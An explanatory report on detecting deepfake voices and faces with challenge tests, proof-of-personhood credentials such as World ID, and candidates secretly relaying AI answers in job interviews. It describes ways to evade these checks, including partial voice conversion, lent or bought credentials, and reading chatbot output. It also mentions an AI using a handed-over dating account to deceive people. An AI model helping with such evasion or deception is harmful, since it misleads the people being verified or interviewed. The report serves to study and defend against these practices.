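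Synthetic voices are harder to detect over the telephone because an ordinary line carries nothing above 4 kHz, and many traces of synthesis lie above that. The prototype was 98.75% accurate on wideband recordings and 94.75% accurate on simulated telephone audio. On the telephone audio, when set so that its two error rates were equal, it missed about 5% of synthetic voices and wrongly flagged about 5% of real ones.

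That error rate would be far too high for a whole network. If one call in 1,000 used a synthetic voice, the system would catch about 950 fakes in every million calls and wrongly flag about 50,000 real callers.

The test voices came from six generators, and the prototype's training data included voices from all of them. One component was trained only on real speech, so all six generators were unfamiliar to it. Banerjee and colleagues hope this component will help detect voices from unfamiliar generators, but its error rate on the telephone audio was 43%, compared with 50% for guessing.

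### D-CAPTCHA's four checks

Passive detection lets the operator keep to what the software does well, such as a calm voice or a face turned towards the camera. Yasur and colleagues designed D-CAPTCHA to prevent this by requiring the software to produce something, rather than recognise something as in an ordinary CAPTCHA.

Simply asking the caller to read out a random sentence would not be enough. It would expose a recording, but a live operator can read any sentence through a voice converter. D-CAPTCHA instead asks for sounds that the converter probably didn't learn to make. The caller first states their name, which gives the system a sample of the voice. They then hear an instruction, such as to knock three times while introducing themselves, followed by a tone. The response has to pass four checks:

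- **Realism:** The response must sound natural. A converter that trained on ordinary speech tends to distort humming or singing.
- **Identity:** The voice must match the sample from before the challenge, so that the operator can't switch the converter off and perform the task in their own voice.
- **Task:** The caller must actually do what the instruction says. Otherwise an operator could avoid distortion by staying silent or talking normally.
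- **Time:** The response must begin within about a second of the tone, which leaves no time to produce it with slower and better software.

A caller who fails any one check fails the whole test. The identity check shows only that the voice hasn't changed, not who the caller is, so the person receiving the call still has to recognise the voice.

Yasur and colleagues tried nine tasks with 20 volunteers and ran the recordings through StarGANv2-VC, the most convincing of the five voice converters they had compared. Depending on the task, the system caught 89% to 100% of the fakes and wrongly flagged at most 2.3% of the real responses. Its accuracy was 91% to 100%, compared with 71% for the best passive detector on ordinary speech. They did not evaluate the time check.

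The realism check seems to account for only part of the improvement. Its best AUC across all the detectors and tasks was 0.982, compared with 0.952 for the best detector on ordinary speech. One detector did much worse with challenges, and its AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.538 when people clapped while talking. The identity and task checks blocked ways to avoid the test and probably also caught fakes that sounded natural enough to pass the realism check.

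Some tasks, such as clapping or coughing, reveal little about whose voice it is, so the operator can briefly switch off the voice converter without failing the identity check. If a task combines talking and clapping, the operator could convert only the speech and add the claps from a second microphone.

### PITCH and a newer voice converter

An early counterpart for video, GOTCHA, tested eight visual challenges on recordings of 47 people. The challenges visibly degraded the face swaps, but the swapping tools dated from around 2022.

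Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger audio test in *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people performing 20 challenges and used FreeVC, a newer voice converter, to turn the recordings into 1.6 million fakes. A program scored each clip on whether the speaker had done the task, how many words a transcription program missed, and how natural the clip sounded.

On ordinary speech, this score had an AUC of 0.560. Its AUC averaged 0.744 over all 20 challenges and 0.887 over the ten best. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those ten for their results on the same data. The AUC on ordinary speech is low partly because the score measures audible damage, and FreeVC does little damage to such speech.

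The challenges varied widely in effectiveness. Speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth gave an AUC of 0.97 and whispering gave 0.92, but clapping gave 0.51. FreeVC turned the claps into bursts of noise, which the program often accepted as claps. Holding one's nose also failed, partly because judges thought only 43% of the genuine recordings followed the instructions.

FreeVC defeated six of D-CAPTCHA's nine challenges, though the two systems were published only about a year apart. Mittal and colleagues used their own score rather than D-CAPTCHA's four checks, so the identity check might still have caught some of these fakes. But a distortion that had exposed the older converter was no longer reliable evidence.

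The researchers then asked people to judge a harder set of clips, half real and half fake, in which the fakes sounded natural and closely resembled the target. The results cover the ten best challenges:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who saw the machine's verdict and could change their minds | 79.4% |
| People, with the machine overruling them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
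| Machine alone | 87.7% |

Decisions were less accurate when people were involved than when the machine decided alone. People who were wrong switched to the machine's correct answer only 45% of the time, while people who were right switched to its wrong answer 30% of the time. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to keep a human in charge, because a wrongly disconnected call can't be recovered, unlike an email in a spam folder.

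PITCH is little trouble for an honest caller, since speaking one sentence in an unusual way takes about six seconds. The researchers did not test it against commercial voice generators, and they note that it would need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

### Gestures against live face swaps

Firc and colleagues tested challenges under conditions closer to a real identity check. Six volunteers took part in a total of 108 webcam sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, swapped their faces using DeepFaceLive in 36 and did so using FaceFusion in the other 36. The swapped video entered the system live through a virtual camera, as it would in an attack. The researchers matched each volunteer with targets of the same gender and broad ethnic group, because mismatches spoil a swap.

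In each session, the person had to hold still for two seconds and then make a random series of gestures, usually six. These could include turning their head, smiling, covering an eye, or doing two things at once, such as covering their mouth while turning left. One program checked that they had made the gestures, while UCF, a passive detector that had never trained on either tool, checked for signs of a swap. UCF had the best average of the ten detectors in Hasan and colleagues' comparison.

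While people held still, UCF separated real sessions from swaps with an AUC of 0.878. Averaged over the gestures in a session, the AUC rose to 0.988. The individual gestures gave more modest results:

| What the person did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or tilted the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
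| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined or sequential actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single type of gesture came close to 0.988, so part of the gain must come from averaging over several gestures. The study compared two seconds of stillness with a longer period of movement, so it can't show how well UCF would have done with an equally long period of stillness. The gestures themselves may have contributed less to the gain than it appears from the headline figures.

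Holding a hand in front of the face made FaceFusion's swaps harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 when the volunteer held still. This had been expected to be one of the best challenges, because a hand tends to disturb a swapped face. The researchers had turned on an option that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, so the volunteer's real hand stayed in the picture. That probably explains the result, but they did not repeat the test with the option off. An interviewer tried the same challenge when he asked a job applicant to hold up a hand, and the applicant refused. With such an option, the applicant might have been able to comply.

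All six volunteers also took longer to complete the gestures with a swapped face than with their own, by a median of 1.0 second (range 0.2 to 1.6). The difference includes the time the software needed to generate the face and pass it through the virtual camera.

A gesture takes almost no thought, so timing one avoids the main problem with timing a spoken answer. But people move at different speeds, and the average delay over a session had an AUC of only 0.732. Timing was most useful when people covered their faces, with an AUC of 0.800. FaceFusion's option for handling hands may therefore hide the visual fault but not the extra delay.

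The complete system combined several detectors with the gesture checks. It missed 2 of the 72 swaps and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). If 2% of applicants used a face swap, only about 15% of the people it rejected would be impostors. A bank could offer genuine applicants it wrongly rejected a second attempt or an appointment at a branch, but about one in nine genuine applicants would need this.

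These figures are uncertain. Four rejections in 36 sessions are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 25%, and that range treats the sessions as independent, although they came from only six people. The volunteers all belonged to one broad ethnic group. Firc and colleagues also discarded an unrecorded number of sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the count of rejections would leave out any honest person who was too slow. Of the eight comparisons with holding still, only the worse result for covering the face is not easily explained by chance, and with eight comparisons, even that one might be a fluke.

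### Why challenges expire

A challenge relies on a weakness in current software, and developers often fix such weaknesses for reasons unrelated to fraud, which can make the challenge obsolete. People who use face filters for entertainment want to be able to touch their faces, and a good voice converter should be able to handle a whisper. FaceFusion's treatment of hands is useful to anyone making a video.

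Choosing the task at random stops an operator from preparing the exact response, but the operator can still practise. Anyone can learn a bank's challenges by opening an account, so the operator can try each gesture beforehand and pick the tool that reproduces them best. If the bank asks for a gesture the tool can't reproduce, the operator can blame a poor camera.

Yasur and colleagues expected some limitations to last because an attacker can rarely find recordings of a target singing or coughing. Mittal and colleagues claim that there will always be some sound a deepfake can't reproduce, since the models don't simulate the physics of speech. That doesn't follow, because a model can learn to imitate a sound without simulating how the body produces it, and FreeVC already handles several tasks that its predecessor failed. Video challenges that disturb the edge of a pasted face will also fail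 if whole-frame generators become fast enough for live calls, because those generators don't rely on pasting a face into a picture.

Organisations that use challenges need to keep testing them against current tools, as Firc and colleagues recommend, and drop those that stop working. A clear failure, such as a face that slides off when the person turns, is still strong evidence of a swap. A pass is informative only if recent tests show that the challenge catches fakes made by a good generator.

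### A real face and a borrowed answer

Cristina Flaschen's job candidate, the one with AI text reflected in his glasses, could have passed all of these tests and gone back to reading the chatbot's answers, because his face and voice were real. A passive detector would have had no synthetic face or voice to detect. He could have turned his head, covered his mouth and whispered a sentence on request, with no face-swapping software to slow him down. He would also have passed D-CAPTCHA by performing the right task on time, in a natural voice that matched the one he used before the challenge.

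The interviewee would have passed all of these tests, apart from the occasional false positive. The gaze tracker might have detected that his eyes kept leaving the interviewer's face, but it would have wrongly flagged him as a deepfake. Even if these tests become reliable enough to keep synthetic faces out of job interviews, an impostor can get around them by hiring a real person to read the script.

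## Proof-of-personhood schemes: what the credential shows and what it cannot

Tests for synthetic faces and voices have to keep up with the software they are meant to detect. A personhood credential avoids this by moving the test out of the conversation. The holder proves once, usually with an offline step, that they are a real person, and afterwards only has to prove that they hold the credential. Adler and colleagues (2024) based the idea on AI's inability to pass as a human in the physical world or to break well-designed cryptography.

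A credential can also limit how often one person signs up. CAPTCHAs don't, as human.tech's *Proof of Personhood Explained* points out, because someone who can solve one can solve a thousand and open a thousand accounts. Security researchers use the term *Sybil attack* for one party pretending to be many. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US telecoms regulator when it asked for public comments on its net neutrality rules.

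### From enrolment to use

Adler and colleagues leave many details open, but a typical scheme would work like this:

1. **Enrolment.** The applicant shows the issuer evidence that they are a real person, for example by appearing in person or presenting a passport. The issuer can be a government, a company or a charity.
2. **One-per-person check.** The issuer makes sure that it has not already given this person a credential. If it relies on passports, it can keep a list of the passport numbers people have used, without recording which credential went with which passport.
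3. **Storage.** The applicant's phone creates a secret private key and a matching public key. The private key stays with the applicant, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials.
4. **Proof.** When a website asks for a credential, the phone proves that it holds the private key to some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
5. **Pseudonym.** The phone also gives the website a pseudonym that it uses nowhere else, so the website can recognise the same credential next time.
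6. **Renewal.** After a while the credential expires, or the issuer checks again that the original holder still has it.

Renewal also helps when someone loses their phone. An issuer that keeps no record of who holds which key can't tell which one to cancel, so if it issues a replacement, whoever finds the phone has a working credential too. If credentials last only a few weeks, the lost one soon stops working.

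### How to prove membership without giving a name

The simplest credential would be a signed certificate that the holder shows to every website. But the certificate would be the same each time, so websites could use it to track the holder. *OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this tracking. The fourth step therefore uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

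One classic version uses powers of a fixed number *g*, in a form of arithmetic where it is easy to raise *g* to a power but infeasible to work out which power someone used. The private key is a number *x*, and the public key is *y* = *g*ˣ. The phone can prove that it knows *x* in three moves:

1. The phone picks a new random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ.
2. The website replies with a random challenge *c*.
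3. The phone sends *z* = *r* + *cx*, and the website checks that *g* to the power *z* equals *t* times *y* to the power *c*.

The website can't work out *x* from *z*, because it doesn't know *r*. Someone without *x* could cheat only by guessing *c* in advance, then choosing *z* and calculating a *t* to fit. If *c* is a long random number, they have practically no chance of guessing it.

The same way of cheating lets an honest holder hide among everyone else on the list. The phone goes through the three moves for every public key at once. The website sends a single random number, and the phone can split it into one challenge per key in any way, as long as the challenges add up to that number. The phone picks the challenges for everyone else's keys in advance and fakes those answers. It can't control the remaining challenge, which is for its own key, so it needs *x* to answer. All the answers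 look alike, so the website learns only that the phone has one of the private keys.

With millions of people on the list, this method would need millions of answers. Practical systems use newer proofs that stay short even when the list is very long.

### A different pseudonym for each service

If a website learned nothing except that a visitor had some valid credential, one person could still open a thousand accounts with it. The website needs to recognise a credential that it has seen before. The phone can calculate a suitable pseudonym from its secret and the website's name:

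pseudonym = H(secret, name of service)

H is a *hash function*, which always gives the same output for the same input but unrelated outputs for different inputs. Nobody can feasibly run it backwards to find the secret. A phone might produce 7c1e… whenever it visits a particular forum and b940… whenever it visits a particular dating site. If the forum bans 7c1e…, the holder can't come back with a new account. But if the two sites compare their records, they can't link 7c1e… to b940…. The issuer can't link them either, because it has only the public key.

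The zero-knowledge proof must also cover the pseudonym, or a dishonest visitor could make up a new one on each visit. Cryptographers call a value like this a *nullifier*, and Adler and colleagues trace the method to digital cash, where it reveals that someone has spent the same coin twice.

Small changes to the formula change the rules. If the phone includes a number from 1 to 3 in the input and proves that it did so, each person can have three accounts that nobody can link. If it includes the current month, everyone gets a new pseudonym each month, so bans expire. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal that builds on the identity systems of EU member states, gives websites no pseudonym. This is better for privacy, but a website can't refuse a returning troublemaker unless the designers add a pseudonym, as the paper acknowledges.

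These protections prevent tracking through the credential itself, but two websites can still link a visitor who gives both the same email address or whose browser has unusual settings.

### What the 2026 framework adds

Adler and colleagues outlined the cryptography but left it to others to define precisely what a secure scheme must do. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides such definitions using *ideal functionalities*, a standard method in cryptography. The researcher imagines a perfectly honest party that performs the whole task, then proves that an attacker on the real protocol can achieve no more than would be possible with the imaginary party. The paper defines properties including resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability between contexts, and gives efficient constructions that achieve them.

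Some proof-of-personhood schemes add a second kind of credential. An authority issues the personhood credential, while people who know each other issue *relationship credentials* to one another. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses both. Two programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event, and each signs a credential stating that they have met and that the other contributes to open-source software. When Alice later asks for access to a software project, she presents her personhood credential and the relationship credential from Bob.

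This lets a verifier ask for evidence that someone is a reputable human as well as a unique one. It would help a software project more than it would help an interviewer, because Bob can honestly confirm that he met Alice and that she writes code, but he can't know what will be on her screen during an interview. The mathematical proofs also cover only the protocol, so they can't guarantee that the authority enrolled real people or that Alice still has her phone.

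### Three ways to establish uniqueness

The one-per-person check is the hardest part, and cryptography can't do it. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible without some central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Designers have tried three kinds of evidence:

| | Government records | Biometrics | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
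| Evidence of uniqueness | A passport or tax number that nobody has used before | An iris or fingerprint that matches nobody enrolled | Enough existing members vouch for the person |
| How someone might get a second credential | Two nationalities, or a renewed passport with a new number | A scan that fails to match their earlier one | Joining through two separate groups of friends |
| Who has trouble enrolling | People without documents | People whom the system mistakes for someone else | People who know few members |

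Government records are the cheapest basis for a credential where they exist. Modern passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, so a private issuer can check a passport without the government's help. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, a University of Maryland dissertation, presents a system for building anonymous credentials from existing government documents. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues.

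Vouching needs no documents or scanners. In Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies that pay a kind of basic income, existing users certify new ones. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) explains that Duniter restricts fake accounts through rules about the network these certifications form, time limits and a licence. Two similar projects instead hand out credentials at physical gatherings, which works because nobody can attend two at once.

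An attacker can create any number of fake accounts that vouch for one another, but has to persuade real people to vouch for them too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes defences that start from a trusted person and follow a few random links through the network. Suppose 10,000 honest people have 20 links each, and 50 of those 200,000 links lead to fake accounts. A walk of ten random steps has about a 0.25% chance of ending up among the fakes. If the attacker pays for 5,000 links, the chance rises to about 22%. These defences also assume that honest people are well connected to each other, so attackers can get around them by targeting people at the edge of the network who have few links.

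### Biometric arithmetic

A phone that unlocks when it sees its owner's face makes one comparison. A biometric issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody who has already enrolled, which gives it far more opportunities to make a mistake. If *N* people have enrolled and the system wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is

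1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ ≈ *N* × *f*

The approximation holds while the result is small. With 10 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a billion, it gives 1%. The same rate causes much more trouble as the scheme grows:

| People enrolled | Wrongly refused if *f* is 1 in a billion | Wrongly refused if *f* is 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
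| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

These rates are examples, not measurements of any system. At a rate of one in a billion, a scheme would wrongly turn away about 50,000 people while enrolling its first 10 million members. A global scheme would need a rate around a thousand times lower.

The issuer can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before it treats two scans as the same person's, but it will then miss more people who return for a second credential. Wrong refusals may also fall more heavily on some groups, because biometric systems can be less accurate for them. A person wrongly refused is in a difficult position, because the only evidence against them is that their eyes resemble a stranger's.

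### World ID at the end of 2026

The largest scheme is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. Applicants look into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their faces and irises. In many countries, they have received some of the project's cryptocurrency for doing so.

Growth in World's number of verified users has slowed. It had reached 10 million by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*, and 16.9 million by that September, according to Eightco (2025), a listed company that invests in World's cryptocurrency. Eightco also reported a goal of 100 million within 12 months, but ten months later it put the total at just over 18 million (Eightco, 2026). Only about 1.1 million users were in North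 America in early 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

World also uses a bigger figure, 39 million, for everyone who has joined, including many people who have never proved that they are unique. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found the same gap in April 2025, when 13.75 million of the 26.1 million holders had not visited an Orb.

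Since April 2026, World has offered three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and an Orb scan. Each service decides which one to require, so "Verified with World ID" can mean anything from an Orb scan checked against 18 million irises to a selfie, which Adler and colleagues consider increasingly easy to fake with AI.

**Video calls.** World ID for Zoom became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how it compares three images of the participant: the Orb's photo stored on their phone, a live selfie taken in the World app, and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture. World will install an Orb in a customer's office so that employees can enrol there.

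The first users include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Pantera and a branch of Bain had already invested in World's cryptocurrency, so their use of the product is weak evidence that other companies want it. World announced the product as part of a set of tools for financial firms but named no bank as a customer.

The three-way match is a stronger check than looking for flaws in the video. A fraudster with a face swap of Arup's finance chief would also have needed the finance chief's phone and a live selfie that passed as him. But the badge does not show a name, so a stranger with a genuine World ID could get one too. An employee who had never met the finance chief would learn only that a real person was on the call.

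In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person lend their World ID to an AI program that acts for them online. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, notes the irony that a company founded to protect people from bots now helps bots use a person's proof of humanity.

If people can delegate their credentials to AI agents, a website can set limits per person rather than per agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that per-agent limits make little sense, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. A ticket seller could instead let each person's agents buy four tickets in total. Adler and colleagues had proposed this kind of delegation in 2024, partly because a website could then suspend the person whose agent misbehaved.

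Delegation makes a credential harder to interpret in a conversation. If a chat participant presents a valid proof of personhood, the verifier also has to know whether a person sent it or an agent did so with a person's permission.

### Bans and orders

Regulators have objected mainly to how World obtains people's consent and how much data it collects. Torpey lists several decisions:

- In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
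- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent.
- In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered it to stop operating, for much the same reason.

The Next Web (2026) also reports that Bavaria's data regulator ordered the deletion of iris data in December 2024, and that Spain's issued a formal warning in February 2026 over breaches of EU privacy law. Some countries have lifted earlier restrictions, so World is not necessarily banned today in every place listed.

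The company said in Fortune (2025) that it stores no personal or biometric data and that a holder's information stays on their phone. But an issuer can check a newcomer's irises against those of earlier applicants only if something derived from the earlier scans still exists. World splits the code for each iris into pieces held by separate organisations, so that none can read it alone. This makes theft or misuse much harder, though the organisations keep the pieces so that they can use them together to recognise a person.

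Deletion also makes duplicates harder to prevent. The more thoroughly an issuer deletes iris data on request, the less it can guarantee that each person has only one credential, because people whose data is completely removed can enrol again as someone new.

### Selling and lending a credential

A buyer can get a World ID without fooling the Orb by paying a real person to have their eyes scanned and then taking over the credential. In May 2023, crypto news outlets reported that sellers in China were offering World IDs registered by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, for around $30 or less.

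Adler and colleagues discuss the sale and rental of credentials as threats and cite examples from similar markets. CAPTCHA-solving services already pay people a fraction of a cent per puzzle to let bots through. Fraudsters can buy photographs of strangers holding up their own passports. One estimate puts the illicit trade in newly registered accounts at between $4.8 million and $128 million a year, a range too wide to establish much more than that the trade exists. The rulings in Kenya and the Philippines are another reason for concern, because people who gave up an iris scan for a small payment might also sell the credential for one.

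*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that World ID's guarantee holds only to the extent that nobody can resell the credential, share it or have an automated agent generate it. The one-per-person limit helps by restricting the supply. People also give up more by selling their only credential than they would if they could easily get another.

A credential is worth less to a buyer if it expires. Suppose a credential costs $30 and a fraudster wants 1,000 accounts. If credentials never expire, the fraudster pays $30,000 once. If each seller has to return every month for a new scan and charges the same fee each time, a year costs $360,000, and the fraudster has to stay in touch with 1,000 people. That would make many spam operations unprofitable, but it would hardly deter someone planning a theft as large as the one from Arup, which needs only a few credentials.

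Matching the holder's face at the time of use is even stricter, because it stops a buyer who has only the phone. It doesn't stop a holder who is willing to help, like the citizen in terrorist fraud who lets someone else use their passport's responses. On Zoom, the holder could pass the check and then let another person use the account, because one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer allows it. That person could even use a face swap to look like the holder. A host can reduce this risk by requesting a new check during the meeting, which the feature allows, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*.

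### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

Even a scheme that works perfectly may harm people who can't or won't join it. If forums and banks require credentials, the 850 million people without documents could lose access to services they now use. Refugees and people who change citizenship may find it hard to keep a credential. Adler and colleagues raise these problems themselves, and add that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials.

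Keeping credentials voluntary may do little to protect people who decline them. Adler and colleagues argue that once trustworthy people verify their AI agents, an unverified agent will look suspicious. They count this as an advantage, but the same reasoning applies to people. Once most members of a forum have a badge, readers may assume that anyone without one is a bot, including those who declined it because they distrust the issuer.

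The privacy protections also depend on people trusting mathematics that few of them can check. A political activist who suspects that a credential can be traced will keep quiet whether or not the suspicion is correct. The issuer can create credentials for people who do not exist, and outsiders can't easily monitor this. Since the system deliberately hides who holds which key, a fake entry on the list looks like any other. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits.

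Defenders reply that the realistic alternative is worse. As AI gets better at imitating people, websites that can't tell the difference may demand passports and selfies from everyone, and then keep a record of what each named person does. A personhood credential at least separates people's identities from the record of their activity. About 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online, and a scheme that accepts other evidence could give them access to services that now exclude them. It could also help people who speak through a synthetic voice, because companies that screen calls for AI could accept a credential from a caller whose voice their software flags.

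Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so nobody has to trust a particular one. This weakens the limit a little, because one person can open three accounts on a forum that accepts credentials from three issuers. That is still far fewer than a bot operator wants. Potential users may not share the critics' fear of governments. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, and participants suggested government supervision of issuers, regular biometric checks, and credentials that expire. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

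The debate also involves commercial interests. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, and their paper acknowledges contributions from an employee of Tools for Humanity. The paper states that it endorses no particular scheme, and its many authors disagree about whether to use biometrics.

### A credential in a relayed conversation

A personhood credential is good evidence that a real person enrolled, and somewhat weaker evidence that the same person is using it now. It is no evidence of who composes the words. The proof happens at a single moment, usually when someone signs up or joins a call, and checks only a key and perhaps a face. It would still be valid if a chatbot wrote everything the holder said afterwards.

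Adler and colleagues give the example of someone with a verified account on a dating site who hands it to an AI, which deceives the people it talks to. They predict that credentials would still "dramatically" reduce the scale of AI-powered deception, though not remove it, because the swindler would have one profile instead of hundreds. They present no measurements to support this. They also concede that the site would have difficulty noticing that a member had handed over the account after signing up. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours.

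The prediction is plausible where deception requires many accounts. If each credential allows one account, a program can argue politics under 1,000 names only if 1,000 real people cooperate, or 334 if the forum accepts three issuers and each person gets a credential from each. The forum can also ban each person, at least until they find another credential. It can enforce the limit and the bans without knowing whether a given post came from an AI.

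Limiting how many accounts a person can hold does not help detect whether someone is relaying an AI in a single conversation. A job candidate who relays a chatbot's answers needs only one credential and can get it honestly. If employers required World ID for interviews, they could exclude synthetic applicants and make it harder for one person to apply under ten names, but a candidate reading answers from a second screen would still be shown with a "Human" badge.

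## Live AI assistance in job interviews

For about $20 a month, a job candidate can use a commercial AI assistant that listens to a video interview and displays suggested replies within seconds. Some also capture the contents of the screen. The candidate only has to read the reply aloud and make it sound natural, without typing anything.

The best-known assistant is Cluely, which grew out of a tool for coding interviews called Interview Coder. Its founders, Chungin "Roy" Lee and Neel Shanmugam, were students at Columbia University. Rumage writes that the university took disciplinary action over a video of how Lee used the tool to get an internship offer from Amazon, which he later lost. Morris (2025) reports in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* that Columbia suspended Lee at the end of March 2025 and that he announced $5.3 million of investment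 about three weeks later. By then, the company was also advertising help with "cheating" on exams and sales calls.

Lee said he didn't consider this cheating and expected the technology to become as ordinary as the calculator. The founders also call standard coding puzzles "useless" because they don't resemble a developer's work. That may be a good reason for employers to change the test, but secretly reading from a script in the current one is still dishonest. Cluely now has many competitors, and several advertise that their tools are invisible to everyone else on the call, even when the candidate shares the screen.

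### How many candidates use live assistance

*State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric, a company that sells AI-run interviews with built-in cheating detection, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. Fabric calls these candidates cheaters but does not indicate that anyone confirmed they had cheated. Its software flags anyone it rates as more than 40% likely to be cheating, so it would flag a candidate at 45%, who by its own estimate is more likely to be honest than not.

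Fabric puts its detection rate at 85% but gives no false positive rate. If *p* is the share of candidates who cheat and *f* is the share of honest candidates whom the software flags, then

38.5% = 85% × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* shows how much depends on the missing number:

| Honest candidates flagged (*f*) | Candidates who cheat (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 28% |
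| 30% | 15% |
| 38.5% | 0% |

Fabric also flagged 30% of repeat candidates in all of their interviews. Vijayvergiya sees this as a fixed strategy of cheating, but the software uses gaze and response timing, so an honest person who often pauses and looks away could be flagged every time. The reported tripling of cheating between July and September 2025 might partly reflect new customers or changes to the software. The salaries in the data are in Indian rupees, and a program conducted all the interviews, so the results may not apply to other countries or to interviews with a person.

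Surveys ask candidates directly, which avoids false positives but depends on honest answers. In Blind's survey of 3,617 users of its app, 20% said they had secretly used AI in an interview at least once, according to HCAMag's *1 in 5 employees admit to using AI in job interviews*. The share of interviews involving AI could be lower. If every respondent had five interviews and those 20% used AI in two of theirs, only 8% of interviews would have involved it.

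Three companies published surveys in 2026, two of them makers of résumé software, and their results differ:

- *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026), a press release about a survey of 500 Americans by Gdoc.io, reports that one in ten had AI prompts during a live interview. It is unclear whether this means one in ten of all job seekers or of those who use AI. The second reading would make it about 4% of the total.
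- Enhancv found that 5.6% of candidates had used AI to feed them answers during an automated interview.
- Kurtuy, in *The AI Workplace Audit*, reports that one in seven AI-using workers got their current job with an AI whispering answers in a video interview. Since 86% of the 1,000 workers surveyed used AI, that is about 12% of them all. Many people have held their jobs since before these assistants existed, so the share among recent hires would have to be higher still, which is hard to believe alongside the other two surveys.

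Hirevue (2025) concluded from its own tests that most candidates weren't using ChatGPT to cheat, though it expected this to change as ChatGPT improved. The company sells AI-scored assessments, which may have influenced its findings.

The best independent figures for 2026 are from Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE), but they count employers rather than candidates. ISE reports that 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection processes, up from 78% in 2024. It also reports that 66% had seen AI misuse in an interview, which is compatible with very little cheating. If every employer interviewed 200 graduates and noticed misuse by one candidate in 185, about 66% of employers would have seen at least one case. The same caution applies to *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025), which reports a survey of 63 interviewers in which 81% of those at large technology companies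 had suspected a candidate of using AI and 31% had caught one.

No independent researcher seems to have measured what share of interviews involve live AI assistance. The surveys suggest that between 4% and 20% of candidates have tried it, and the rate is probably higher in technical jobs. A vendor's figure of four in ten counts candidates suspected of cheating, so it doesn't show that four in ten actually cheat.

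### An experiment with ChatGPT in early 2024

The most informative test of whether interviewers notice AI help comes from interviewing.io, a website where software engineers practise with professional interviewers. Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* reports that the company recruited experienced engineers who were looking for work and believed they could cheat without getting caught. It told them to rely on ChatGPT rather than their own skill. The interviewers thought the study was about how predictable their decisions were.

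Each interviewer asked one of three kinds of question. Some took a problem word for word from LeetCode, a website of coding puzzles. Others modified a LeetCode problem, for example by asking the candidate to sort four kinds of item instead of three. The rest wrote a custom question that didn't match anything online. The company ran 37 interviews, of which 32 were usable. In the table, the numbers of passes were calculated from the published percentages, and the last column shows which true pass rates are compatible with the results from such small groups.

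| Question | Interviews | Passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 | 8 (73%) | 39–94% |
| Modified | 9 | 6 (67%) | 30–93% |
| Custom | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5–57% |

Candidates on the site normally pass 53% of practice interviews. Mroczka calls the 73% pass rate (eight of eleven) significantly better, but at the normal rate, eleven candidates would get eight or more passes about 16% of the time. The gap between published and custom questions is more convincing, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

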